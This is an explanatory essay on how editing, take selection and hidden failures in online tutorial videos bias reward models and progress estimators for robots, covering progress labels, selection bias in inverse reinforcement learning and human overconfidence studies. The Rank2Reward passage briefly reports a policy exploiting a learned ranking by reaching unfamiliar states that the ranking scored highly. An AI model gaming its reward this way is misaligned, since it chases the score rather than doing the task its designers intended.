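Two frames from a single shot at normal speed keep their correct distance in steps, but TimeRewarder divides that distance by the length of the whole video. An unedited minute counts as a sixtieth of the job in the full recording of the tap and a fifth in the five-minute version. Editing one stage therefore changes the reward for all the others.

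### Which edits each signal survives

Speeding up an entire video evenly doesn't change the position labels, because t and T shrink by the same factor. TimeRewarder's distances stay practically the same for the same reason, but a plain count of steps shrinks in proportion.

| Edit | Position in the video | Steps to the goal | Frame order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video sped up evenly | Unchanged | Too few steps | Unchanged |
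| One stage sped up | Stage too small, others too large | Too few steps across that stage | Unchanged |
| Jump cut within a stage | Stage too small, some states missing | Too few steps across the cut, some states missing | Unchanged for the remaining frames |
| Setback removed | No example of the setback | No example of the setback | No example of the setback |
| Finished result shown first | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
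| Takes spliced out of sequence | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Frame order is the most robust of the three. Trimming and speed changes can't put a later frame before an earlier one, so every remaining pair keeps the correct label. Alakuijala and colleagues make a related point about bodies that move at different speeds. A robot arm may work half as fast as a person, but the states can still rank in the same order of distance from the goal. This argument applies to a steady difference in speed, but not to two videos with different cuts, as the example with the two routes shows. Rank2Reward only compares frames from the same video.

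Rank2Reward as a whole is less robust than its labels. Yang and colleagues found that a policy could exploit a ranking trained only on demonstrations by reaching unfamiliar states that the ranking scored highly. They therefore trained a second network to distinguish demonstration frames from the robot's own, and reduced the reward for states that didn't look like a demonstration. If most videos skip the fitting stage, a robot working properly under the sink will be in states the demonstrations rarely contain, and the second network would probably reduce its reward.

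Many tutorials open with a shot of the finished result, so even frame order is not a reliable measure of progress. Suppose the tap video begins and ends with 15 seconds of the new tap running. The position labels for the two shots average 0.025 and 0.975. If the shots look alike, a network that minimises squared error will predict 0.5 for a finished job. A method based on temporal distance will treat matching frames from the two shots as 285 seconds apart.

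Showing the finished tap both before and after the repair gives the ranking contradictory labels. If the preview and the closing shot are equally long, the finished tap comes first in half of the pairs that compare it with work in progress, and those pairs label it as less advanced. The scores that best fit all these pairs put the finished tap about halfway through the job. If the closing shot were three times as long as the preview, the finished tap would rank above roughly three quarters of the work. In practice, music or a title might help a network tell the preview from the ending, and other videos without a preview would reduce the error.

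Liu and colleagues describe the same kind of averaging in unedited footage. A hand reaching for a drawer can look the same as a hand withdrawing after putting something inside. If one picture is four steps from the goal and the other is one step away, the network predicts 2.5 for both. They suggest giving the network several recent frames, which would show which way the hand is moving. This wouldn't help with the preview, because the frames around it also show a finished tap.

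Splicing causes similar errors on a smaller scale. If the man films a close-up of a connector after finishing the job and inserts it into the fitting stage, the new tap may be visible behind his hand, so the video shows a finished tap as an intermediate state. A viewer will recognise that the close-up was filmed later, but the frame numbers don't indicate this.

A setback that the maker cut can't be detected from any of the signals, but keeping it in wouldn't produce correct labels either. If he fits the tap, finds a leak and takes the tap out again, position labels keep rising while he removes it, and frame order ranks the empty hole as further along than the fitted tap. Cutting the setback therefore removes some wrong labels for a method that assumes steady progress.

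The effect of cutting out a setback depends on the kind of setback. An empty tap hole also appears early in the job, where it has a low progress label, so a model that judges single pictures may still lower its score when a robot takes the tap out. A cracked sink doesn't look like any earlier stage, so if video makers cut every shot of one, the model has no example from which to learn that a cracked sink is worse than an intact sink with no tap.

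### Progress estimates from counting frames

A network can also predict position labels well without learning much about the task. In many collections, the number of frames elapsed is a good clue to how much of the video remains. *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues, 2023) tested whether progress predictors used anything better than this frame count.

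Researchers trained three published methods and two simpler networks to predict what fraction of a video had elapsed (p = t/T) without knowing its total length. The videos came from UCF101-24, which covers 24 activities such as cliff diving and walking the dog; Breakfast, which shows 52 people cooking in 18 kitchens; and Cholec80, which contains 80 gallbladder operations. The researchers also built a baseline that ignores the picture. At frame 500, for example, it predicts the average progress that the training videos had reached by frame 500.

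The networks generally did no better than frame counting. The researchers also replaced every frame with random noise, so networks with a memory could use only the number of frames so far. On UCF101-24 and Breakfast, most networks did at least as well with noise as with the real video. On Cholec80, however, the real video was more useful than noise, and two of the five networks slightly outperformed frame counting, probably because certain surgical tools appear at predictable stages.

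De Boer and colleagues also trained networks on random segments at varying speeds, so that counting frames no longer helped. On UCF101-24, every network's accuracy dropped to about that of always answering 50%. On Cholec80, the results stayed close to those of the frame counter.

The networks could use visual information. On artificial videos of a progress bar filling at an uneven pace, all five beat frame counting, which was wrong by 12.9 percentage points on average. De Boer's team concluded that the real collections didn't contain clear enough visual evidence of progress for this task. The study covers only a few methods, all now old, and the team couldn't fully reproduce the published accuracy of one. It is best read as a warning that a good score doesn't necessarily show that a network used the images.

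A model can estimate progress through a tutorial by counting frames instead of following the task, and editing could make this shortcut more effective. Makers often aim for a standard length, and the closer the videos in a collection are to that length, the more accurate estimates from frame counts will be. A model could then predict progress through a typical YouTube video quite accurately while having learned little about the task shown.

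Later methods try to block the shortcut or add better labels. GVL shuffles the frames so that its model can't estimate progress by counting them. The usual test is still whether its estimates match the original order of the video. *Event2Reward* (2026) combines time-based labels with relations between moments in a recording, so its estimates can stay level when the robot stalls and fall when it loses progress.

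The newest models do use the image, but elapsed time still strongly influences their estimates. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 uncut videos of real robots and included two controls that don't use the video, one that reports elapsed time and one that always predicts rising progress. When finished attempts at a task were compared, the best evaluators' final scores identified the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases. During an attempt, however, most evaluators followed elapsed time when it diverged from the state of the task.

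The models were especially weak when progress fell. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, had the best overall result for detecting falls when it viewed the frames in sequence. Of the falls it reported, 74% were real, but it found only 24% of all falls. Liang and colleagues also point out that any score that rises with time will agree with frame order on a successful demonstration. The control that reports elapsed time would therefore get full marks on that test without using any frames.

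## Why successful takes make tasks look easy and risky methods look safe

A single unbroken take at normal speed avoids the timing errors that cuts and speed changes cause, but it can still mislead viewers about how hard a task is. A cook demonstrating how to toss a pancake may drop four on the floor and upload only the fifth toss.

### One visible attempt out of five

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the maker publishes a success with probability s₁ and a failure with probability s₀, the success rate among published attempts is

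p·s₁ / (p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀)

When makers never publish failures, s₀ is 0 and the fraction equals 1 for every p above zero. The visible success rate would be the same whether the cook's p was 0.2 or 0.9.

The work behind the video would depend heavily on p. A person who keeps trying until something works needs 1/p attempts on average, which is five at p = 0.2 and 1.1 at p = 0.9. About a third of cooks with a p of 0.2 would need more than five. If each attempt takes three minutes, because the cook has to fry a new pancake, a cook with a p of 0.2 would need 15 minutes on average to get a successful toss, and the viewer would see only the last three.

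Collecting more videos doesn't help, because 900 published successes could come from 1,000 attempts with a 90% success rate or from 4,500 attempts with a 20% success rate. A few published failures would help a little. If makers published failures at a twentieth of the rate of successes, the visible success rate would be 83% for the hard task and 99% for the easy one. The hard task would then look harder than the easy one, but its visible success rate would still be far above the true 20%.

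A successful take can contain other clues to how hard a method is. The cook may look nervous or advise viewers to practise over the sink, and a model trained on general information about kitchens may predict that tossing is harder than using a spatula. That prediction may well be right, but successful takes alone can't show how often tossing fails.

Makers who choose the cleanest of several successful takes make the task look quicker and more predictable than it is, if the cleanest take is usually the shortest. Suppose a successful take lasts between 4 and 10 minutes, with every length equally likely. The average is 7 minutes, but the shortest of five takes averages 5 minutes, and its length varies only about half as much. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, a maker would need 25 attempts on average to collect five successful takes.

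### How an editor's choice becomes the actor's preference

Selection can also distort what a machine infers about people's goals. Inverse reinforcement learning observes behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), so a method needs a rule for choosing among them.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the most random model of behaviour that still matches the demonstrations on certain features, such as how long a person uses each tool. Under this rule, the probability of a trajectory τ, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, grows exponentially with its total reward R(τ). *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the formula as

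P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. People in this model mostly do what they value, with some variety and some mistakes. The learner searches for the reward function that makes the demonstrations as probable as possible.

Editing adds another factor. Let s(τ) be the selection probability, the chance that a trajectory, once it has happened, appears in the published data. A trajectory has to happen and then get through the selection, so its share of the published data is proportional to the product of the two probabilities:

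P(τ | published) = exp(R(τ))·s(τ) / Z′ = exp(R(τ) + log s(τ)) / Z′

Here Z′ is a new constant that makes the published shares add up to 1. The result has the same form as the original formula, with R + log s in place of R. If a learner treats the videos as a complete record and its reward function is flexible enough, it will therefore recover R + log s, up to a constant, and attribute the editor's choice to the person in the video.

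Suppose a furniture restorer likes sanding tables by hand and by machine equally, and does each half the time. Hand sanding is dull to watch, so he uploads 6% of those jobs and 60% of the machine jobs. His videos therefore show machine sanding ten times as often as hand sanding. The learner concludes that he values machine sanding log 10, or about 2.3 units, more than hand sanding, although he values them equally.

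The error enters training through the feature counts. Each step adjusts the reward to reduce the difference between the average features of the demonstrations and those predicted under the current reward. Training stops when the predicted use of the sanding machine matches its use in the uploads, which is much higher than its use in the workshop.

The bias depends on how much more often the restorer publishes one kind of job than another, not on how small a share he publishes overall. If he uploaded a random 1% of all his jobs, log s would be the same for every trajectory and would become part of the constant.

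A learner can't separate R from log s using the videos alone, however many there are, because a restorer who strongly preferred the machine and uploaded everything would produce the same mix of videos. The formula in *X-MEN* (2022) has a similar extra factor, the probability that the surroundings produce the recorded changes of state. A learner that knows how the surroundings behave can allow for that factor, but to allow for s it would need to know how the editor behaves.

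The derivation assumes that makers publish a trajectory whole or not at all. It covers take selection and publication selection, but not jump cuts, which join states into a sequence that never occurred.

### A pancake toss that works one time in five

The formula also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true of many household tasks. Suppose successfully tossing a pancake has a reward of 1.2, because guests enjoy it, and successfully turning it with a spatula has a reward of 1. Failure has a reward of 0 either way.

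| | Tossing | Spatula |
|---|---|---|
| Reward when it works | 1.2 | 1 |
| Chance that it works | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| True expected reward | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| Average reward in published successes | 1.2 | 1 |

Published successes overstate a method's expected reward by a factor of 1/p, where p is its success rate, so the overstatement is largest for the riskiest method. The factor is 5 for the toss and only 1.11 for the spatula. A robot that chose the toss on this evidence would average 0.24 per pancake instead of the 0.9 it would get with the spatula. The toss would have to work more than three times in four to be the better choice.

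Penalising failures more heavily doesn't change the rewards estimated from published videos. If a failure has a reward of −1, perhaps because somebody has to clean the floor, the true expected reward falls to −0.56 for the toss and 0.8 for the spatula, but the estimates from the successful videos are still 1.2 and 1. A robot would soon discover the difference if it practised with a reliable success signal, but it wouldn't discover it from the videos alone.

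Basic maximum-entropy learning has trouble with chance even when the record is complete. The exponential formula treats a lucky landing as part of what the cook chose, when he chose only to toss. If each outcome's exp(R) has a weight equal to its probability, tossing counts as though it were worth

log(0.2·exp(1.2) + 0.8·exp(0)) ≈ 0.38

instead of 0.24. The spatula only rises from 0.90 to 0.93. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the bias from chance one of the method's main theoretical drawbacks, and points to a later version, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, that addresses it. In the later version, people choose each action without knowing how chance will turn out.

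That change models the cook better but doesn't correct for selection. A method's share of the published successes depends on how often people choose it and how often it works. For a single choice, a learner that relies on those shares recovers each method's expected reward plus log p. The added term is −1.6 for the toss and −0.1 for the spatula, so the learner underestimates how attractive tossing is to cooks.

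If 1,000 cooks choose as the later version assumes, with probabilities proportional to exp(0.24) for tossing and exp(0.9) for using a spatula, about 341 toss their pancakes and 68 succeed. The other 659 use a spatula and 593 succeed. Tossing makes up 34% of the attempts but only 10% of the successes.

In success-only data, tossing the pancake appears rarely but always works. A learner that infers value from how often people use a method will therefore underrate the toss, while one that infers value from results will overrate it. The methods based on temporal distance are in the second group, because they reward whatever leads to the finished state in few steps. They would favour the toss even more if it took less time than working a spatula under the pancake.

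Makers who like a spectacle can also hide how much rarer successful tosses are than successful spatula turns. If these cooks upload nine in ten of their successful tosses but only one in ten of their successful spatula turns, they post about 61 toss videos and 59 spatula videos. Tossing then looks popular and completely reliable.

### Weighting videos by their chance of publication

If researchers knew the selection probability of each video, they could undo part of this. Inverse-probability weighting counts every published trajectory 1/s times, so that it also stands in for similar ones that nobody published. The corrected average of any quantity f is

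Σ f(τ)/s(τ) ÷ Σ 1/s(τ)

with both sums taken over the published trajectories. Statisticians use the same idea for surveys in which some groups answer less often than others. In maximum-entropy learning, the weights cancel the factor s, so the learner recovers R instead of R + log s.

In the pancake example, each tossing video gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and each spatula video gets a weight of 10. The 61 tossing videos then count as about 68 and the 59 spatula videos as about 590, which restores the true mix of successes.

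The 339 failures remain missing, because a failure with s = 0 has no video to weight. Avoiding the division by zero would not help, because no published trajectory resembles the missing ones and no weighting of the existing videos can represent them. In the corrected data, tossing still succeeds 100% of the time.

Very small selection probabilities cause a milder version of the problem. If 1% of failed tosses reached the web, viewers could find about three of the 273 that ended on the floor. Each video would have a weight of 100, so one more or less would change the estimated number of failures by 100. The weights are also only as accurate as the estimates of s, which researchers can't calculate from published videos alone.

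A random sample of failures would make the correction practical. The introduction to *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a study of how people learn from selected business successes, describes an established approach for rare outcomes. Researchers collect many successes, add a small random sample of failures, and correct for the unequal sampling. To do this, they need only some of the failures, but they must know how they sampled them.

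Lifchits and colleagues also describe a narrow case in which successes alone support a valid conclusion. If a feature is more common in a representative sample of successes than among all attempts, attempts with the feature succeed more often than attempts without it. For example, if researchers knew from a survey that 34% of pancake attempts were tosses, and found that tosses made up only 10% of the successes, they could infer that tossing succeeds less often than average. If they also knew that 66% of all attempts worked, they could calculate the 20% success rate for tossing.

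The successes need to be representative, which is hard to achieve with online videos. Tosses make up 51% of the uploads from cooks who favour spectacle. A researcher who compared that figure with the survey's 34% would conclude that tossing improves the chance of success.

### Stating the number of attempts

Robot researchers publish selected successes too. Rosen, Tellex and Konidaris (2020) proposed a checklist for honest demonstrations in *Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos*. Under the checklist, researchers should display the playback speed, show where they have joined footage from different trials, identify supporting equipment such as motion capture, and state how many trials it took to get the successful one in the video.

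The researchers took their bad examples from their own videos and those of their collaborators. In one, a person uses virtual reality to make a distant robot stack cups. The successful attempt appears in one continuous shot, but the video doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Another shows a robot making cookies, but some footage has been removed, and viewers can't tell whether the remaining shots came from a single trial.

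To let viewers estimate p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, makers would have to disclose at a minimum how many attempts they made. If makers stop at their first success, p is roughly the number of videos divided by the total number of attempts behind them. An estimate from a single video is very imprecise, since success on the fifth attempt is compatible with a p anywhere from under 1% to about 60%. A hundred videos that averaged five attempts each would put p at 20%, give or take about 4 percentage points.

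A count of takes has to distinguish failures from rejected successes. "Take five" might mean that the cook dropped four pancakes, or that he tossed all five perfectly and chose the fifth for its light. Reporting "two successes in ten attempts" would remove the ambiguity.

Trial counts on published videos would still leave out the people who never succeeded. If every cook had a 20% chance of success on each attempt and gave up after dropping five pancakes, about a third of them would publish nothing. The rest would report an average of 2.6 attempts, which suggests a success rate of 39%. Correcting for this requires knowing something about when people stop trying.

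Rosen and colleagues also recommend that researchers keep all their recordings, upload them with the shorter video where possible, and pick out the failures to show where the system goes wrong. Full recordings would provide examples of dropped cups as well as a count. But a maker could add the count alone to a caption with almost no effort and without showing embarrassing footage. The checklist is a first draft for robot laboratories, and makers of home tutorials have no comparable reason to follow it.

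### What repeated watching does to human confidence

People also become overconfident after watching skilled performances. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments with 2,225 participants. In the largest, 1,003 people rated from 1 to 7 their chance of pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes on the first try. Some had watched a video of a man doing the trick either once (5 seconds) or 20 times in a row (60 seconds). Others had read instructions or waited for the same 5 or 60 seconds.

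People who watched once gave an average rating of 3.12, and those who watched 20 times gave 3.91. More time with the written instructions made no significant difference (3.01 against 3.14), and neither did more time to think.

Three further experiments compared predictions with performance. Participants threw a single dart, attempted a moonwalk that 100 other people later rated, or traced a maze on a track pad that reversed their movements. In the dart experiment, one group made the predictions and another threw the darts. In the other two, the same people made the predictions and performed the task.

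| Task | Prediction after 1 viewing | Prediction after 20 viewings | Result after 1 viewing | Result after 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart (0–100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk (rating from 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Maze tracing (0–100%) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Predictions rose significantly with repeated viewing in all three tasks, but actual performance did not differ significantly in any of them. In the dart experiment, people who had seen the throw 20 times rated a bull's-eye as easier than did those who had seen it once (2.88 against 2.07 on a seven-point scale). They also put their own chance of hitting one at 32%, compared with 20%.

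Viewers of the tablecloth video seem to have gained confidence from following the performer's movements, and seeing the trick succeed 20 times wasn't enough. In another experiment, Kardas and O'Brien showed the video to 400 people and cropped out the performer for half of them. Those viewers still saw the cloth come away and the dishes stay up. With the performer visible, 20 viewings raised participants' sense of having learned the skill from 2.15 to 2.95 on a seven-point scale. Without him, the rise from 1.83 to 2.07 was not significant.

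The viewers lacked the feel of the task. In the final experiment, 145 museum visitors watched someone juggle bowling pins 20 times. Holding the pins for a minute, without juggling them, lowered their estimate of how much they had learned from 3.06 to 2.23. Neither reading the pins' weight and dimensions nor writing an explanation of the technique had a significant effect.

Later work found a similar effect with a much more demanding skill. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022) asked people to imagine having to land a small plane in an emergency. Half first watched a silent video, just under four minutes long, of pilots landing a plane. It didn't show what the pilots' hands were doing, and a retired airline pilot called it "100% useless" as instruction.

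In the first experiment, with 198 people, the video raised confidence in landing without dying from 29.4 to 37.8 on a 100-point scale. In a second experiment, with 582 people, confidence rose from 28.8 to 34.2. The pilot had estimated the true chance at 10–15%, so even people who hadn't seen the video were too confident.

The replication was only partly successful. In the first experiment, the video also raised people's confidence that they could land a plane as well as a pilot, but in the second, the overall difference was not significant. When the question about matching a pilot came first, the video had almost no effect on either answer. Jordan and colleagues found this order effect in an exploratory analysis, so it needs its own test, but it suggests that a reminder of what expertise involves may be enough to prevent the illusion.

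The video made participants more confident in themselves without making flying seem less specialised. Both groups rated the expertise needed to land a plane at about 4.4 out of 5 in the first experiment and 4.5 in the second. *Semantic context produces overconfidence in one's ability to perform highly specialised skills* (Jordan, 2022) extended this work to 11 experiments with 3,529 people, including some on understanding spoken Danish after watching a clip with English subtitles.

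The parallel with a learned reward model is therefore looser than it seems. Kardas and O'Brien varied how many times participants watched, but all of them saw only a success. A program that estimates a success rate from outcomes would give 100% whether it saw one clip or 20. It would also give the same answer with the performer cropped out, whereas people's answers changed. The missing sense of touch is a closer parallel, since a robot can learn no more about a bowling pin's weight from video than a museum visitor can.

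Experiments on selected evidence are closer to the success-rate argument. Lifchits and colleagues showed people five start-ups that had each reached a value of a billion dollars, and one founder of each. Some participants saw only founders who had graduated from university, and others saw only dropouts. Both groups could see the same companies because each company had at least one graduate and one dropout among its founders. The participants then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout had founded such a company, with a one-dollar bonus if they were right.

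People who had seen examples of dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than people who had seen examples of graduates. The analysis included only people who had correctly answered questions about the bias in the examples, so they knew that somebody had chosen the examples to fit one side.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong evidence that people neglect selection in a game where they learned from the outcomes of other people's investments. In an earlier version of the paper, Barron and colleagues note that this happened even though participants had full information about how the data arose.

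Participants in both studies made a mistake like that of a learner that treats published videos as a complete record. They knew about the selection and still didn't allow for it. A program can apply the weights consistently if it has the selection probabilities, but these are difficult to obtain, and it also needs at least a few of the failures, which are difficult to obtain too.

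## What missing effort and abandoned plans hide about failure tolerance

A cook who drops four pancakes and uploads only the fifth toss hides both his success rate and how much failure he tolerated. Viewers can tell that he was willing to try once, but not that he accepted four failures, a dirty floor and 12 lost minutes to get one good toss.

### What effort reveals about value

People often judge how much someone wants something by what that person will go through to get it. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people reason this way from infancy. In this account, observers assume that a person weighs the reward of an outcome, R, against the cost of the actions needed to get it, C, and picks the plan with the highest utility, U = R − C. They expect the person to do nothing if every plan has negative utility. Observers then infer the rewards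 and costs that would explain the person's choice. The theory describes how ordinary people understand each other, and real decisions can be less tidy.

In one of the team's experiments, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, then cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. Although the puppet had taken each treat once, the children concluded that it preferred crackers, because it had chosen cookies only when they were easier to reach.

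An action that takes a lot of effort is better evidence of a high reward than one that takes little. Someone who crosses the kitchen for a pan may want it a little or a lot, but someone who drives across town for it probably wants it a lot.

The same reasoning works for repeated attempts. Let p be the chance of success that the cook expects from his next attempt, V the value of a success to him, and c the cost of one attempt. Trying again is worthwhile if

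pV > c

so a cook who tries again shows that V is greater than c/p.

Earlier versions of ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, used a very similar rule. According to *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014), the value of a way of acting was its success rate, p, times the value of the goal, V, minus its average cost, c. The success rate was the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, with one imaginary success included in both counts from the start. The expected p is therefore 1 before the first attempt, 1/2 after one failure and 1/5 after four. If a cook follows this rule, making a first attempt shows that V > c, and making a fifth after four failures shows that V > 5c.

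If each attempt takes three minutes, five visible tosses show that a success is worth more than 15 minutes of work to him, while one shows only that it is worth more than three. Speeding up the footage also makes each attempt look like less work. The value he places on a success (V) may still be very high, but the edited video gives a learner no reason to infer that.

An uncut recording can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating the cook's tolerance for failure. He wants a video as well as a pancake, so he may accept four failures on camera that he would not accept on a weekday morning.

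### Children who watch adults struggle

Watching someone make an effort can change how long the observer keeps trying. Leonard, Lee and Schulz (2017) tested this with infants of about 15 months in *Infants make more attempts to achieve a goal*. One group watched an adult try for 30 seconds to get a toy out of a container, then for another 30 seconds to detach a toy from a clip. She succeeded only at the end of each period. A second group watched her succeed easily at each task three times in 30 seconds. A third group saw no demonstration.

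The experimenter then gave each infant a music toy with a large button that did nothing, and left the room for up to two minutes. The table shows the median number of times the infants pressed the button.

| Experiment | After effort | After easy success | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (102 infants) | 22.5 | 12 | 11 |
| Replication (80 infants) | 18 | 9 | Not tested |
| Adult did not address the infant (80 infants) | 18 | 13 | Not tested |

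The last result is weak because it was no longer significant once the researchers removed outliers. Effort seems to have more influence when the adult makes eye contact and speaks to the child, as many video makers do with their audience.

Easy success resembles an edited tutorial, with several clean results and no struggle. Infants who saw it pressed the button about as often as infants who had seen no demonstration, so the experiment gives no sign that a polished performance discouraged them. Infants pressed more after watching someone struggle and then succeed.

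Leonard and colleagues suggest that the infants may have learned either the value of effort in general or only that toys in this setting are hard to operate. Infants who expected the toy to work easily may have decided that it was broken. The second explanation concerns difficulty more than failure tolerance, but an editor who cuts the struggle removes the evidence for both.

The adult in these experiments always succeeded in the end, partly because pilot tests suggested that infants lost interest when she failed. *A New Look at Infant Problem-Solving* included failure in an experiment with 18-month-olds. An adult pulled a rope to bring a boxed toy within reach, succeeding immediately, on the fifth pull, or never. The researchers then presented the infants with a toy secretly fixed to the table and measured how long and how hard the infants pulled, and whether they sought help. Comparing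 the demonstration that succeeded on the fifth pull with the one that never succeeded separates the effect of effort from the effect of success, but online tutorials rarely show an attempt that never works.

### What quitting adds

If p never changed, a cook who found the first attempt worthwhile would find every later attempt worthwhile and never quit. People stop because failures lower their expectations, or because they run out of eggs, time or patience.

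Under the ACT-R rule, a cook who stops after dropping five pancakes expects a sixth attempt to work with a chance of 1/6. He stops because the expected value of that attempt, V/6, is less than the work it would take, c, which puts an upper bound of 6c on V, the value of success. Because he made the fifth attempt, V/5 must have been greater than c, which puts a lower bound of 5c on V. Success is therefore worth between 15 and 18 minutes of work to him.

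Infants seem to judge how much someone values a goal from both the effort they make and the effort they refuse. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 infants an animated character that could approach two others. In the first of three experiments, it jumped a low barrier to reach one of them but refused a medium one. For the other, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. When both were later equally easy to reach, infants expected the character to choose the one it had worked harder for. Across all three experiments, they looked for about 27 seconds when it chose the one it had worked less for and 22 seconds when it made the expected choice. Longer looking is a common sign of surprise.

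The refusals show which companion was worth more. The first was worth less than a medium jump, and the second was worth more than one. If an editor had kept only the successful jumps, viewers would know only that the first was worth at least a low jump and the second at least a medium one, so the first could still be worth more.

Failed attempts also affect how people interpret a refusal. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds saw one puppet start a musical toy on the first try and another start it only after several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort. If an editor had cut that puppet's failed attempts, the two refusals would have looked the same.

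Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. If a medical study ends after five years, the researchers know that the surviving patients lived at least five years, but not how much longer they will live. Success censors failure tolerance in the same way. A cook who succeeds on his fifth toss was willing to fail at least four times, but nobody finds out whether he would have accepted ten failures. If the video leaves out the four failed tosses, the known minimum drops to zero, and viewers learn nothing about his tolerance.

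The cooks who quit would provide the missing upper bounds on failure tolerance, but they usually upload nothing. When cases are missing from the data entirely, statisticians call it truncation. It is worse than ordinary censoring because researchers may not even know how many such cases there are.

Unedited videos of successes would still give an indirect clue to how many failures cooks tolerate. If tosses work one time in five and nobody ever quits, about a third of the successes should come on the sixth attempt or later. If a large collection contained none, the cooks were probably giving up after five failures. Take selection removes this clue by making every success look like a first attempt, so the videos are as consistent with a limit of one failure as with a limit of a thousand.

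Both bounds depend on people stopping at a sensible point. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) analyses agents that give too much weight to immediate effort and don't realise they will do so again later. Such an agent can start a worthwhile task and abandon it partway through. If the agent also has a sunk-cost bias, so that the reward seems larger the more effort it has already put in, there is no limit to how much it may put in before stopping. So whether someone quits or struggles for a long time doesn't prove how much the goal was worth.

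### Two opposite errors about failure

Suppose half of all takes fail, and makers publish 50% of the successful takes and 1% of the failed ones. Out of 1,000 takes, viewers see 250 successes and 5 failures. A maximum-entropy learner that treats these videos as a complete record recovers R + log s instead of R, so it adds

log(0.01/0.5) ≈ −3.9

to the reward for failure relative to success. The people in the videos appear to abhor failure, although the makers' choice of what to publish produced the whole penalty.

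With a penalty of this size, a reward of 1 for success and a reward of 0 for doing nothing, a robot should attempt a task only if it expects to succeed at least 80% of the time. It would never have tried to toss a pancake with a 20% chance of success. If makers published only 0.1% of failures, the penalty would grow to 6.2. If they published none, the data would set no upper limit on the penalty, and only programmers' restrictions on the reward function would keep it finite.

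Other methods produce different errors from the same videos. A learner that separates people's choices from luck can explain why failures are rare without attributing it to a dislike of failure. If it estimates the odds from the videos, it will put the failure rate at only 2%, rate the task as safe, and have very little evidence of how much people mind failing.

A model that only learns to score the frames it is given may never account for why some events are missing. Its score for a pancake on the floor depends on which familiar frames the scene resembles. If that score is close to the score for a pancake in the pan, dropping one barely lowers the robot's score, so the scores give it no reason to stop tossing.

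| Assumption behind the method | Likely conclusion about failure | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| People choose whole courses of events, and the videos are a complete record | People strongly dislike it | The robot avoids reasonable risks |
| People choose actions, luck affects the results, and the videos show the true odds | It hardly ever happens | Risky methods look safe |
| None about events outside the videos | It costs whatever similar-looking scenes cost | The cost is arbitrary and may be zero |
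| Anything unlike the videos is bad | It is bad because it looks unfamiliar | The robot also avoids harmless new situations |

The first error can also occur outside inverse reinforcement learning. The log-probability of a video includes log s, so reward models that score robot footage by its probability can directly include the penalty for failure.

### Limits on retries, damage and lower standards

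The six-minute shelf tutorial doesn't show how many loose plugs the woman would accept before changing her method, or whether she would call a builder after an hour or a weekend. Estimating how much she wanted the shelf wouldn't fully answer these questions, because she could have separate limits for time, money and damage to the wall.

The tutorial also leaves out the patch of filler behind the bracket. A robot that learned only from such videos might treat an extra hole as forbidden because none of them shows one, or as harmless because the bracket hides it.

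Requests for help are also likely to disappear. If the woman phones a friend who tells her which anchor to buy, she can leave out the call and film herself using the anchor. In the video, she then appears to have known what to do. A robot that learned from it would have no example of when a person stops experimenting and asks for help.

Published results may be better than what people accept at home. A cook may eat a torn pancake but make another one for the video. A robot trained on the finished videos could keep redoing work that its owner would have accepted.

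Even complete recordings wouldn't settle whose tolerance for failure the robot should copy. A homeowner drilling into a wall can accept a risk that a tenant can't, and the video may not show who would pay for the repair.

### How polished footage makes people look more rational

Most methods allow for human error through a rationality parameter, β. The probability that a person chooses an option with reward r is proportional to exp(βr). At β = 0, people choose at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the best option.

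Suppose choosing the right drill bit earns one more unit of reward than choosing the wrong one, and people choose the right bit 80% of the time. The odds of a right choice are 4 to 1, so β is log 4, or about 1.4. If makers publish half of the takes with the right bit and 1% of the takes with the wrong one, the odds in the videos are 200 to 1. A learner given the rewards will estimate β at about 5.3 from the videos, which implies that people choose correctly 99.5% of the time.

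The increase is 3.9, the same as the false penalty for failure, because the choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in reward. From the missing mistakes, the learner infers a stronger preference if programmers fix β, or greater rationality if they fix the reward.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it. When a person makes a mistake, its probability under their true reward falls exponentially as β rises, so the learner becomes confident in a wrong reward that makes the mistake look deliberate. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains one of the best explanations at any β, so a low estimate is safer.

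The drill bits show how this could affect a robot at home. Suppose the robot is unsure which bit its owner prefers and sees her pick up the wrong one. This is 4 to 1 evidence that she prefers the wrong bit if the robot uses the correct β, but 200 to 1 evidence if it uses the β from the edited videos.

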